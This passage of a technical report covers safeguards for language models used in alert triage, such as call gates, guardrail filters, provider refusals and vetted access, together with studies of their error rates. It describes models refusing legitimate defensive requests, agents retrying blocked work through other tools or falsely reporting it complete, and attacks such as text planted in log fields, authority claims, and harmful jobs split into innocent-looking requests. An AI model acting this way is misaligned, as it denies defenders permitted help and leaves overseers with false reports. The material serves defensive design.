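It makes sense to give different recipients different answers. The log records every field. A registered program gets a short code such as "purpose not listed", and an analyst at the console gets the same reason in a sentence, with a note on how to ask for an exception. An agent gets only "request failed". *KAIJU*'s external service is compatible with this, since it returns a reason to the gate, which need not pass it to the model. Thresholds and matched text should stay in the log, because an honest developer rarely needs them. Developers need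 to check where their software puts error messages, because many agent frameworks paste them into the model's next prompt.

### Secrets, planted text and volume

People sometimes type their password into the username field by mistake. A refusal log that copies usernames would then contain working passwords, which more people may be able to read there than in the original system. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar leak in which a travel assistant books a flight correctly but its logging software stores the customer's card number in plain text. They propose tracking the share of sensitive fields that the software masks before storage. Even 99% may not be enough, since it leaves 100 of every 10,000 such fields readable. If the log goes to a cloud service, it can also send out the text that the gate had kept inside.

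Planted text can also reach a model through the record of refusals. If the records contain usernames and an analyst asks an assistant to summarise the week's refusals, the model reads any text an attacker put in those usernames. That text has lost its label, as it would in a stored summary. The record should therefore hold only labels, counts, a hash, and the alert number as a pointer to the alert.

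The purpose field is a less obvious way for untrusted text to enter the record. A refused purpose is one that isn't on the permitted list, so it can be any string the requester sends, including a paragraph of instructions. The gate can store the purpose if it matches a name the team has registered, permitted or not. Otherwise it should write "unrecognised" and keep a hash of the string.

If a refusal record holds a hash instead of the log text, the original log lines may be gone by the time someone needs them. NIST lets each organisation set its own retention period, but expects it to keep records for as long as investigations or legal duties require. A hash proves very little without the original text, so organisations should keep the log lines behind a refusal for as long as they keep the refusal record.

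The remaining problem is the volume of records. In a hypothetical SOC with 1,000 alerts a day and three requests per alert, a gate that refuses one request in five produces 600 records a day. Reviewing them at a minute each would take ten hours and add a second queue for a team that bought the model to relieve alert fatigue. Zhang and colleagues suggest first running fixed filters that need little compute, then using a model only for risky or ambiguous cases. That model would also be a caller, so its requests should go through the gate too.

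Grouping the 600 records by requester, purpose and failed rule may reduce them to a dozen lines, so most of the summarizing doesn't need a model. Sorting those lines by number of refusals would put the most interesting ones near the bottom. A single refusal from a reporting script that is calling the model for the first time deserves a look before the 540 from a release that everybody already knows about.

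## Joining the checks and testing the gate

A complete gate runs the checks together, adds a limit on the number of calls and records the outcome. This sketch is an invention, like the policy it enforces:

```
gate(request):
    reasons = empty list
    requester = authenticate(request.credential)

    if requester is unknown:
        add "unknown requester"
    else:
        if request.purpose is not on the requester's list:
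            add "purpose not listed"
        if any field is less trusted than the policy permits:
            add "text from an outsider"
        if the alert's risk band does not permit calls:
            add "risk band"
        if reasons is empty and the requester has no calls left:
            add "no capacity"

    if reasons is empty:
        write record (allowed)
        call the model
    else:
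        choose the alert's next step
        write record (refused, reasons, next step)
        return the refusal
```

The gate looks up the alert's risk score itself, because a program that supplied the score could choose its own risk band. If a check breaks, the gate adds a reason such as "risk score unavailable" and refuses the call. The capacity limit, say 60 calls a minute for each requester, keeps a burst of alerts from running up the bill.

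### The failed logins, twice

Suppose the policy has the strict origin rule, which permits only inputs at least as trusted as fixed-form values. The triage service first requests a summary with all 40 usernames, then retries with only their count.

| Check | With the usernames | With only their count |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | triage service, known | triage service, known |
| Purpose | summarise an alert, listed | summarise an alert, listed |
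| Origin | outsider text, not permitted | fixed form, permitted |
| Risk | 0.55, middle band, permitted | 0.55, middle band, permitted |
| Capacity | not checked | 12 of 60 calls used |
| Result | refused: "text from an outsider" | model called |

The first request fails only because of its input's origin, so it would fail even if every username were harmless. The second passes because the count is a fixed-form value. The alert stays open in the tier 1 queue during both attempts, and the successful call only adds a summary to it.

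### Why the order matters

Authentication comes first because the purpose check depends on who is asking. The capacity check comes last so that refused requests don't count against the allowance. Otherwise, a faulty program that repeats a forbidden request could use up the calls it needs for permitted work.

The order of the other checks affects running time only if one of them is slow. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls inside an experimental operating system. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools.) The fixed rules and the record take 11.3 microseconds per call, while a check by a language model takes about 358 milliseconds, about 30,000 times as long. It makes sense to run the rules first and stop at the first refusal, as the gateway mostly does. But one set of policy rules, which takes about two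 microseconds, runs after the model check, so the model still checks calls that those rules forbid.

An invocation gate doesn't need to stop at the first failure to avoid unnecessary model work, so it can run all its quick checks and report every failure. Remote lookups are the likely exception. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) measured a median of 53 milliseconds for an online service that authorises tool calls, including about 20 milliseconds to look up the agent's permissions.

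In a gate that stops at the first failure, the order of the checks also determines which reason goes into the record. If the capacity check came first, the gate would record a flood of requests for verdicts as "no capacity", and somebody might raise the limit. Uchibeke's service stops at the first failure, and in a public contest to trick a banking agent, it gave "unknown capability" as the reason for 1,453 of its 2,419 refusals. The service checks capability before amounts and recipients, so the tally doesn't show how many of those requests also broke another rule.

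### Where the alert goes after a refusal

The line that chooses the alert's next step is easy to leave out, because the gate refuses calls correctly without it. If it is missing, the triage service receives an error, and its code may treat "no answer" as "nothing found" and close the alert.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* instructs its final judge, a language model, to avoid a similar mistake. The judge may not call an alert a false positive merely because searches found no supporting events. Either the evidence must show a harmless explanation for the activity, or the alert itself must contain no sign of an attack. A refused call provides even less evidence than an empty search because nothing has been examined.

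The next step after a refusal should depend on the reason for it. An alert in the high band should go directly to an analyst. If the gate has run out of capacity, the alert can wait in a queue for another attempt, but it should go to a person after a set deadline. If the gate refuses a request for a summary, a fixed rule can often produce one without a model, such as "40 failed logins, 40 different usernames, five minutes".

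A simple rule can also order the waiting alerts. *CT0* (2026), which presents a model trained for security work, tested such a rule on 1.59 million recorded alerts. It grouped the alerts and assumed that analysts could review a quarter of the groups each hour. With the groups ordered by number of alerts, analysts would have seen 42.4% of those linked to labelled events, compared with 6.0% under the model's ordering. A random order would have shown them about 25%. The model received only alert signatures and rough counts, so the test is weak evidence about models with better information. Counting alerts is a reasonable way to order a queue, but it is a bad basis for closing alerts because it missed more than half of the relevant groups.

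### When a check breaks

In *Parallax* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions, every layer fails closed, meaning that it blocks the action if it crashes or times out. The worst outcome is then a blocked legitimate action, which *Parallax* treats as better than a harmful one. That is hard to dispute for an agent that transfers money. A refusal may do more harm in a security team's work, because an attack continues while the alert waits, so the usual assumption that refusing is harmless may not hold there.

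Son's gateway denies every tool call on the system if its language model is unavailable. Suppose a SOC used it to control an agent that searches logs and isolates infected machines. A model outage during an attack would stop the harmless searches along with the risky actions, and the analysts would have to do both by hand.

The attack could also help overload the gateway. The model checks calls one at a time, at about 2.8 a second. If an attack raised 1,000 alerts and the agent made three tool calls for each, the last call would wait about 18 minutes. Son writes that the gateway logs every decision, but in the published pseudocode, a refusal because the model is unavailable is the only kind that isn't recorded. A team investigating the incident later would need those records.

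When an invocation gate fails closed, the harm depends on how much work the model was saving. Without the model, analysts using the complete pipeline in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* would receive 17.8 false positives a day instead of 5.8. That exceeds the study's budget of ten a day but is bearable for a while, and the model could not close any attacks. The effect would be worse in the invented SOC with the high-band bypass. If its 1,000 alerts arrived in one day and the gate failed closed all day, analysts would receive all of them instead of about 219. At five minutes each, the additional alerts would take 65 hours to review, and a real attack could be near the end of the queue.

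Failing open means allowing calls when the check breaks. Summaries continue, but outsider text reaches the model and confidential data may reach the provider. An attacker who can crash the check can therefore bypass it. Uchibeke's service fails closed by default and lets operators choose to fail open during development or migration, with a note in the log.

A team can decide separately for each check what the gate does when that check fails. If the risk score is missing, the gate can treat the alert as high-risk and send it to an analyst. If only the call counter has failed, letting calls through may do no harm beyond extra spending, as long as the provider enforces its own spending limit.

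Google made a similar choice after a worldwide cloud outage on 12 June 2025. A faulty policy entry had repeatedly crashed a service that checks quotas and policies. In its report, which Ventrata reposted on its status page for customers, Google promised to isolate the check so that it fails open. Failing open is sensible for quotas, where a missed check mostly means some excess use, but it would be a poor model for the origin check, which protects the analysis from hostile text.

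### Ways round the gate

The simplest way to bypass the gate is to use a second API key, the secret that gives a program access to the model provider. For example, an old reporting service might still use a key that a developer created for a trial last year. The gate would have no record of these calls, but the provider's usage figures for each key would show them. Those figures wouldn't include a key from a private account, but a firewall that lets only the gate reach the provider's servers would block calls made with one.

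The gate should also run as a separate program. Son points out that a safety library inside the agent's own process has no more privileges than the agent, so the agent can skip it or change its result. A triage service with a built-in gate has the same weakness if somebody takes over the service.

Testing whether the gate covers every route requires a list of the routes. Son's inventory found 59 paths from an agent to the rest of the system. The gateway controlled 43 of them and ten needed no check, but the other six reached resources such as storage or the network without a check. An earlier version of the work claimed complete coverage of 123 paths, but Son withdrew that claim after the new count.

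Comparing totals can also reveal a gap. At the easiest level of Uchibeke's contest, attackers obtained 588 forbidden transfers, but the policy service had approved only 581. The other seven happened before the service was fully connected.

### Changing the policy

A gate that cannot be bypassed still allows whatever its policy permits. In one of *KedgeFlow*'s twelve tests, a deliberately permissive policy approved a harmful command to take a server out of use, and the command went through with a valid permission.

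A policy change needs as much care as a code change. Google had introduced the new checking code region by region, but the faulty code path did not run until a policy entry triggered it. According to Google's report, as quoted by Willison (2025), the entry contained blank fields and spread worldwide within seconds. Google says a feature flag, a switch for turning on new code gradually, would have exposed the fault before release (ITPro, *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*).

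The team could apply a new gate policy to one requester first and have a second person approve it. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) recommends running old cases through the new policy and listing every decision that changes. This is useful because a small edit can look harmless. If "summarise an alert" becomes "summarise", the list may show that the gate now also permits summaries of staff emails.

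### What to measure

Two error rates describe the gate's decisions:

`forbidden calls allowed = forbidden calls that passed / all forbidden calls`

`legitimate calls refused = legitimate calls refused / all legitimate calls`

Either number is easy to perfect if the other is allowed to get worse. In the hardest level of Uchibeke's contest, none of 879 attempts succeeded, compared with 74.6% of 788 attempts in the easiest. But the hardest level's policy permitted no capabilities and had a limit of $0. The result shows that the service enforced a total ban, but not how well the service would separate legitimate transfers from forbidden ones. Uchibeke, who founded the company behind the service, also notes that participants chose their own level.

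Son tested the gateway on 101 invented tool calls, 37 dangerous and 64 harmless. The full gateway allowed 7 of the dangerous calls (19%) and refused 9 of the harmless ones (14%). Without the language model, it allowed 27 of the dangerous calls (73%), and Son concludes that fixed rules are not enough. That conclusion is fair for rules that are expected to recognise dangerous content. An invocation gate's rules have an easier task because they only compare a purpose with a closed list and an origin with a label. But when a request matches the list, they are no better than Son's rules at detecting dangerous content.

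Mohsenzadegan and colleagues define their false-allow rate as a share of all cases, not just forbidden ones. If 50 of 1,000 calls are forbidden and the gate allows ten of them, that rate is 1%, even though the gate allows 20% of the forbidden calls.

Neither error rate shows what happens to the alerts, so a team should also record how long each alert waits for a decision after a refusal and how many never get one. An average can hide the worst cases. If 95 alerts wait ten minutes and five wait all weekend, the five matter most. When an attack raises three alerts and a refusal leaves one without a decision, the team may only detect the attack later, but it could miss an attack that raises a single alert.

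### What each check contributes

An ablation removes one part of a system and repeats the test to find out what that part does. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues did this with VeriWeave, which checks actions proposed by company AI agents and returns "allow", "review" or "deny". If several rules apply, it returns the strictest result, and if none apply, it returns "review". The researchers generated 60,000 cases in 30 batches, some with attacks such as outdated or forged evidence. Attack success is the share of attacked cases that VeriWeave allowed when it should have reviewed or denied them.

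| Part removed | Accuracy | Wrongly allowed, of all cases | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Check for required evidence | 71.3% | 28.7% | 57.2% |
| Priority of "deny" | 76.8% | 21.2% | 0% |
| Review of unknown actions | 86.0% | 12.8% | 14.3% |
| Human review | 90.0% | 8.9% | 0% |
| Use of the policy valid at the time | 91.6% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Check for contradictions | 98.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

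After three of the removals, no attacks succeeded, but VeriWeave wrongly allowed between 7% and 21% of all cases. A team that tested only attacks would have judged the removed parts unnecessary. The contradiction check made almost no difference, possibly because few of the generated cases depended on it.

The same method would work for an invocation gate. For example, a team could replay a month of requests without the origin check and count the additional model calls. If removing a check changes nothing, another check may already cover the same requests, or the test may contain no requests that the check would refuse.

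### Watching before refusing

Before enforcing a new rule, a team can run it in observe mode, where the gate records what it would refuse but lets every call through. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) compared observe mode with enforcement and with no monitoring. Six models were given access to simulated tools in six fields, including finance and law. Most scenarios were attempts to get the model to retrieve forbidden data, but two in each field were legitimate requests. Running the scenarios repeatedly, with different system prompts and wordings, produced 17,420 usable runs.

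Observe mode made no detectable difference to the models' behaviour. The share of runs without a forbidden attempt changed by at most 2.7 percentage points. This was expected, because the models could not detect the monitoring, and it means that observations made this way reflect normal behaviour.

Enforcement didn't noticeably reduce forbidden attempts either, although the test could have missed effects smaller than about 10 to 13 points. Under the neutral prompt, it did reduce leaks, meaning runs in which a forbidden call put personal data in the answer, by 6 to 31 points. Some of that reduction may have come from removing personal data from the tools' output, which enforcement also did. If a gate's callers include agents, a steady number of refusals doesn't mean the gate is failing, because the agents may keep trying. With ordinary programs, the number should fall once developers fix the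 code.

The rules also flagged 147 of 3,887 legitimate runs, or 3.8%. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 92 of these and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for none. In one run, DeepSeek found the setting it was asked to check, then requested the entire configuration. That second request was arguably not legitimate even though the task was, so someone has to read such cases before counting them as errors.

Observe mode lets forbidden calls through, so a team should enforce the obvious rules immediately and observe only the doubtful ones. It also can't show what callers do after a refusal. Cartagena and Teixeira report, as a preliminary observation, that some models retry through other tools and a few produce output saying that a blocked task was completed. If a triage agent did the latter, the ticket might describe an investigation that never happened.

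Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend moving gradually from observation to enforcement, starting with well-understood actions. They also advise tracking reviewers' workload, since overloaded staff may approve requests mechanically or bypass the gate. The observation period should be long enough to include rare work. Two weeks of records could miss a quarterly report, which the gate might then refuse on the day it is due.

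### Tests written by the policy's authors

VeriWeave scored 98.9% accuracy on cases whose correct answers follow the same ideas about evidence and review as the system. Such a test can find programming errors, but it can't show whether the policy is right. If the policy omits a legitimate use, the test probably omits it too.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues provide a rare check on this. They wrote another 150 cases based on EU and Austrian rules and stored each system's answers. Two people then labelled the cases independently, without seeing those answers. VeriWeave's accuracy fell to 80%. All 30 errors were actions that VeriWeave sent to review but both people would have allowed. They made up 37.5% of the 80 actions that should have passed.

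The researchers' own provisional labels also differed from the human labels in 30 cases. Each time, the provisional label required a review that the two people thought unnecessary. These appear to be the same 30 cases that VeriWeave got wrong. If so, VeriWeave would have scored 100% against the provisional labels. Two standard policy engines, OPA and Cedar, made the same number and kind of errors with equivalent policies, which suggests that the policy was too strict and the code was working as intended.

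A language model, Gemma 4 31B, agreed with the two people in 97.3% of the cases and never wrongly allowed an action. This doesn't make it a safe replacement for the rules. Only 70 cases called for a review or a denial, so the model could wrongly allow up to about 4% of such actions and still have made no such error in this test. The two people also agreed with each other on all 150 cases, so the cases may have been clearer than real ones.

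A SOC can build a better test from its own observe-mode records. Analysts who didn't write the policy could label a sample of real requests as forbidden or legitimate, without seeing what the gate would have done. The sample should include many different requests, because 500 copies of the failed-login summary request test no more than one copy does. Forbidden requests may be too rare to appear in a random sample, so a colleague, preferably one who has never read the policy, would have to write some.

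## Prompts, guardrail filters and the provider's own refusals

A gate controls whether a call takes place, but not what the model does with the text. In a permitted summary of the failed logins, the model could still describe the attack as harmless or repeat a password that somebody typed into the wrong field. Instructions in the prompt, guardrail filters and the provider's own refusals depend on the text itself, so they can act on such a call and cover more than a gate does. They are less reliable, however, because a language model usually has to interpret that text.

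| Restriction | What it works on | Who controls it | What it can catch that a gate misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | everything in the model's input | whoever writes the prompt | unwanted behaviour during a permitted call |
| Guardrail filter | the input, the answer or both | the team that runs it, or a vendor | hostile text in a permitted field; secrets in an answer |
| Provider's refusals | the request as it reaches the provider | the model's developer | harmful requests from an authorised account |

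### Telling the model what not to do

A developer can forbid something by adding a sentence to the prompt. That sentence can express rules that a gate cannot check, for instance that a summary should describe the pattern in the usernames without giving a verdict. Such wording helps, as Pandey and Bhujang found when their prompt marked log fields as data.

Prompts work much less well as a substitute for permissions. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) used 200 tasks in which the tool that best fitted the request was outside the agent's role, such as a payment tool for a data analysis agent. The model had to pick one tool from a list of 71 to 182. It did this with no guidance, with a prompt that listed the permitted tools and forbade all others, or with a proxy that removed the forbidden tools before the model saw the list. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model picked a forbidden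 tool.

| Model | No guidance | List in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, because the model never sees the forbidden tools, and if it names one anyway, the proxy checks the call again and blocks it. This added about 1.5 milliseconds per request on a single machine. An invocation gate offers the same kind of certainty, because if it refuses a call based on where the usernames came from, no wording in them can reverse the refusal.

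The prompted list gives less predictable results. Llama and Qwen are about the same size, but Qwen broke the rule nine times as often. Uppala concludes that general ability doesn't predict which models will obey, although three models are too few to settle that. Claims of authority were especially effective at getting around the rule. When the user claimed a senior role, Haiku picked a forbidden tool in 96% of tasks without guidance and in 22% with the list. Such claims don't affect a gate, because it identifies the requester by a credential.

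The first test forced the models to pick a tool, which probably made the prompts look less effective than they would be in practice. A second test let the models answer without a tool and included 100 requests that no permitted tool could fulfil. With the list in its prompt, Haiku called no tool for 99% of these requests. Llama, which had obeyed the list best in the first test, did so for only 13%. After the proxy removed the forbidden tools, Llama still tried to call something for 71% of them. Removing a tool therefore doesn't stop a model from attempting the job another way. A SOC agent with no tool for closing alerts might write "harmless, no action needed" in a ticket, with much the same effect.

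Removing tools also had mixed effects on legitimate work. On 140 permitted requests, Llama's success rate was 82.1% with the proxy and 77.9% with the list, while Qwen's was 48.6% with the proxy and 60.7% with the list. The proxy never denied a permitted call, so Uppala attributes the differences to the set of tools shown to each model.

Larger and newer models have similar trouble following rules set in a prompt. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) gave three of them the same prompt, which required explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 cases five times, deciding whether to execute, ask for confirmation or refuse. GPT-6 Astra allowed every dangerous case and never refused outright. Of 59 disguised dangerous commands, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash allowed 56 and Claude Opus 5 allowed 53.

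These figures make the models look more permissive than they were. Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, because an agent working alone might approve its own request. Astra asked for confirmation in about a third of all its decisions, so a person on duty might have stopped some of the commands it "allowed". But these requests also interrupt legitimate work. Opus asked for confirmation in 28.0% of its decisions on harmless cases, and DeepSeek in 62.7%.

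The models were also inconsistent. Even at the setting that should minimise randomness, they gave the same answer all five times in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Each decision cost $0.22 on average, and the most expensive model cost roughly 400 times as much as the cheapest. At that average, the earlier hypothetical SOC with 3,000 requests a day would pay $660 a day just for permission decisions.

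Jing's alternative combined fixed rules with a sandbox that limits what programs can change. It let through 7.7% of the disguised attacks and blocked 11.1% of the harmless tasks, though these figures are only loosely comparable with the models' because the samples differed. Without the sandbox, 30.8% of the attacks got through, so moving a decision into code doesn't by itself make it accurate. Jing's rules, like those in Son's gateway, were used for the harder task of recognising dangerous commands.

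### How guardrail filters check inputs and answers

A guardrail can try to distinguish a mistyped name from an instruction planted in the same field, which a gate can't do. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) uses NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, to put several filters around a model that responds to alerts.

Fixed rules in the SIEM would check the failed logins first. They search the log line for known attack phrases, encoded text and excessive length, and cut or mask what they find. In the input check, a language model then receives the alert with a list of warning signs, such as attempts to override instructions, and answers whether any are present. If any are, the alert goes no further. Otherwise, the main model chooses one of four actions (block an address, delete a file, stop a process or do nothing) and gives its reasons.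 In the output check, a language model reviews that answer before it reaches the dashboard or the software that acts on it.

Much of the output check doesn't need a language model, because ordinary code can test without error whether the answer has the right format and names one of the four actions. A model is more useful for the rest of the check, which looks for claims that the system carried out an action when it did not. The main prompt also includes an instruction to block the address whenever there are several failed logins, and a fixed rule could do that without calling the model.

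When one of the model-based checks blocks something, the system raises a high-severity alert in the SIEM so that an analyst learns of the attempt. This is an advantage over a gate, because a block by a filter suggests that somebody planted text. An origin rule refuses every username an outsider typed, so its refusals don't indicate whether the text was hostile.

Gazani and colleagues tested the design with 20 planted texts. The SIEM rules caught three and the model-based checks caught 18, with at least one caught by both. One of the two texts that the model-based checks missed took control of the main model. With so few texts, the true miss rate of these checks could be as high as 32%. The same model did both the analysis and the checks for attacks, so text that fools it in one role may well fool it in the other.

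*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, which shares two authors with that study, reports a larger test and includes the figures for delay and false blocks that the study lacks. The test used 200 hostile texts and 1,000 harmless log lines. The first row of the table gives the result when the model had to spot the hostile texts without guardrails.

| Set-up | Hostile texts caught | Harmless lines blocked | Model calls per request | Median time |
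|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 25.0% | 0% | 1 | 0.31 s |
| Guardrails | 94.5% | 0.1% | 3 | 14.14 s |
| Fixed patterns, then guardrails | 95.0% | 0.1% | 2.88 | 14.11 s |
| Small model, then guardrails if suspicious | 58.0% | 0% | 1.15 | 0.18 s |

A request that passes needs three model calls in a row: the input check, the main call and the output check. At 14 seconds per request, a burst of 1,000 alerts would take almost four hours to process one at a time. The researchers ran everything on one Apple computer, so better hardware would shorten the delay. They consider it acceptable when a person approves each response anyway, but too long for decisions such as whether to let someone log in.

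Using a small model as a first filter removed the delay but also much of the protection, because hostile texts it judged harmless skipped the guardrails. When the guardrails confirmed each "harmless" answer, the detection rate returned to 95.0%, but the average rose to 3.64 model calls per request. The fixed patterns were a better trade-off because they needed no model calls, blocked no harmless lines and caught all 50 texts that used the disguises they were written for. However, they can't catch hostile text without a known disguise.

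The 94.5% may not hold for attacks on triage. The hostile texts in the test came from public collections of jailbreaks and were put inside log lines. Someone hiding an intrusion would write something else, such as the innocent explanations that got alerts closed in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*. A check that looks for instructions could easily pass these explanations, while an origin rule would stop them. The rate of false blocks may also be higher in triage, because the harmless test lines came from ordinary system logs, whereas the lines behind an alert have already triggered a detection rule.

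False blocks can be far more common when a filter reviews each step an agent takes. *SkillHarm* (2026), which studies attacks through the files that teach an agent a task, tested two models as step-by-step reviewers on 200 recorded runs. GPT-5.6 Terra missed 4% to 12% of the successful attacks but blocked 40% to 42% of the runs without a successful attack. Sonnet 5 blocked fewer of these runs (14% to 26%) but missed more of the attacks (36% to 44%).

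Repeated checks may explain part of the difference from the log test. If a filter wrongly blocks 3% of steps, and its errors are independent, it will stop 37% of harmless 15-step runs. An investigation that makes many searches about one alert would have the same problem, even if the filter looks accurate on single log lines.

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compared small trained classifiers, commercial services and general language models as filters. Some classifiers answered in less than a tenth of a second, while general models that had to reason step by step took up to 8.9 seconds. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the products they tested, and the general models are now old. A classifier built to detect prompt injection scored 0.996 out of 1 on one collection of attacks but only 0.451 on very long prompts. This matters to a SOC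 because alerts with many log lines attached can also be very long.

By the time a model-based filter blocks the usernames, a model has already read them. Running the filter locally, as both SOC studies did, at least keeps the text inside the company. Running the gate first still makes sense, because the filter then reads only text that a model is allowed to read.

A filter on the model's answer can catch things that no check before the call can. The output check in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation* looks for personal details, passwords in connection strings and internal network addresses. The study did not measure how many leaks this check catches. The check could also hinder analysts, who often need the internal address to find the affected machine. A better rule for a SOC might allow such addresses on the analyst's screen and mask them in anything that leaves the company.

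### When the provider's model refuses

Providers train their models to decline requests that could help attackers, but defenders use the same vocabulary, so the models sometimes refuse them too. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals.

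The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of requests that didn't. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but they didn't compare the same requests with and without these words, so some of the gap may come from differences in what the students asked for.

The word list alone doesn't explain the refusals. When the researchers predicted refusals from a numerical representation of the whole request, they scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using only attack vocabulary and statements of authority, they scored 0.57. Replacing a few words may therefore not be enough to avoid a refusal.

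Telling the model that the work was authorised seemed to make refusal more likely. Models refused 21.8% of requests with such a statement, compared with 11.6% of those without. After the researchers reworded refused requests to remove the statement, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop could be chance, because a refused request may succeed on a second attempt even if it is unchanged. The highest refusal rate, 50%, was for requests with both attack vocabulary and a statement of authority, but judging from the other rates, there were only about ten of these.

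The models' suspicion is understandable, since an attacker can type the same sentence and a model that sees only text can't verify it.

For a SOC, the refusal rates by task matter more than the average. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack, 34.3% of those about malware and none of those about log analysis. A model would probably summarize failed logins, but it might refuse requests later in the investigation if one of the logins succeeded and the intruder left malware behind. The three models in the study date from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date. A team can measure its own rates by running a few hundred past requests through the model it uses now.

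A person can rephrase a refused request, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent might fail silently and report the task as complete. A pipeline therefore has to recognise model refusals, record them separately from gate refusals and send the alert to an analyst. Otherwise, an attacker might benefit from planting text that triggers a guardrail or makes the model refuse to process the alert.

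The security company Irregular proposes a more consistent basis for refusals. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* describes two prompts that asked for identical actions but stated different intentions. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other. Irregular's framework ignores stated intent and rates each request as low, moderate or high on five points:

- how much of an attack the answer would carry out
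- how much harm could follow if the user is an attacker
- how much technical expertise the answer would show
- how much it would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for such things

A policy then turns the ratings into decisions. One very restrictive example policy allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate benefit to defenders. A request to summarize the failed logins should pass even this policy. A request to rebuild an attack from a server log, to find out whether it would have worked, would probably fail because of its risk, even though a defender may have an excellent reason to ask.

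As with a gate, somebody can read the policy and predict its decisions. But a gate's inputs exist before anyone reads the request, while these ratings require judging its content. So far, experts assign them by hand, and Irregular says practical use would need automatic classifiers. The framework also evaluates each prompt separately, so an attacker can split a harmful job into requests that look innocent. The UK AI Security Institute paid for part of the work.

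Irregular wants models to disregard stated intent, while Campbell and colleagues want them to consider authorisation. Models can do both if the provider verifies the user's identity outside the conversation.

### Vetted access for defenders

In February 2026, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives approved users fewer refusals when they do security work that could also serve an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026), individuals verify their identity online, and companies apply through an OpenAI representative. In April, OpenAI added higher tiers and a model that it had trained to refuse less.

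OpenAI introduced its current programme, Daybreak, in May, shortly after its rival Anthropic launched a security coalition called Project Glasswing (WAM, *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity initiative*, 2026). On its *Daybreak* page, OpenAI invites defenders to apply, offers $1 billion in credits and promises to keep "trusted access and action under human control".

Since August, Daybreak has had two tiers. According to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, the Blue tier provides general models for defensive work such as analysing malware and reviewing code. The Red tier adds models trained to find vulnerabilities and test whether they can be exploited. One of these, GPT-5.6-Cyber, is meant to refuse fewer high-risk requests. Ordinary alert triage shouldn't need either tier, but a team that analyses malware might want Blue.

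Vetted access is the provider's version of a requester check. It identifies the customer but not the program making the call, so an approved company still has to decide which of its programs may use the more permissive model. Approval also makes the company's key more useful to a thief. A gate can reduce that risk by reserving the permissive model for malware analysis and using an ordinary one for summaries.

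Under the programme, a SOC may have to choose between fewer refusals and having no data stored. Help Net Security reports that the permissive models may come with limits on zero data retention (where the provider keeps no record of requests). Similar limits may apply on third-party platforms, where OpenAI has less information about who is using the model and why.

Some companies will get the models through a security vendor instead. ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program* describes a scheme in which vendors build vetted access into their products but keep direct access to the model. The customer benefits without applying for access, but its own gate can't control the calls that the vendor's product makes.

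### Why limits at the provider are still needed

An invocation gate protects only the company that builds it. Most users of language models will never build one, and attackers have no reason to. The provider's refusals apply to all of them and require no work from them. An intruder with stolen analyst credentials could also ask for attack code under a permitted purpose and pass the gate's checks on requester and purpose, but the provider may still refuse the request.

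Campbell and colleagues object that refusals burden defenders more than attackers, who can switch to models without such limits. This is a good argument for vetted access but a weaker one for removing the limits, because if the strongest models refuse to help with an attack, the attacker has to use a weaker model, do more of the work by hand or spend time getting around the refusals.

How much the provider can enforce depends on who runs the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models after training. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products. Ansari concludes that they are ready only where the company running the model cooperates and its users have low to medium capabilities. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are mostly one person's judgment, although a second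 rater checked seven of the mechanisms and gave five of them exactly the same rating.

Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can remove limits inside the model while leaving controls on the surrounding platform in place. A SOC that runs an open-weight model on its own machines might fine-tune it to stop refusing malware analysis, and lose other refusals in the process. Anyone who then gained access to the model could ask it for help with an attack, so the team would need a narrow whitelist and firm control over access.

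## Limits on what the model's answer can do

Gates, prompts, filters and refusals control what the model reads or says. A team can also call the model freely and restrict what its answer can change. If the model wrongly suggests blocking the company's own mail server, the suggestion does little harm if it only appears on an analyst's screen, but a lot of harm if software carries it out.

In the strictest version of this approach, the model can only advise. A looser version lets it pick from a fixed list of actions, and an even looser one lets it propose actions or whole plans that code then checks. A team can add human approval to any of these versions.

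### The model as an adviser

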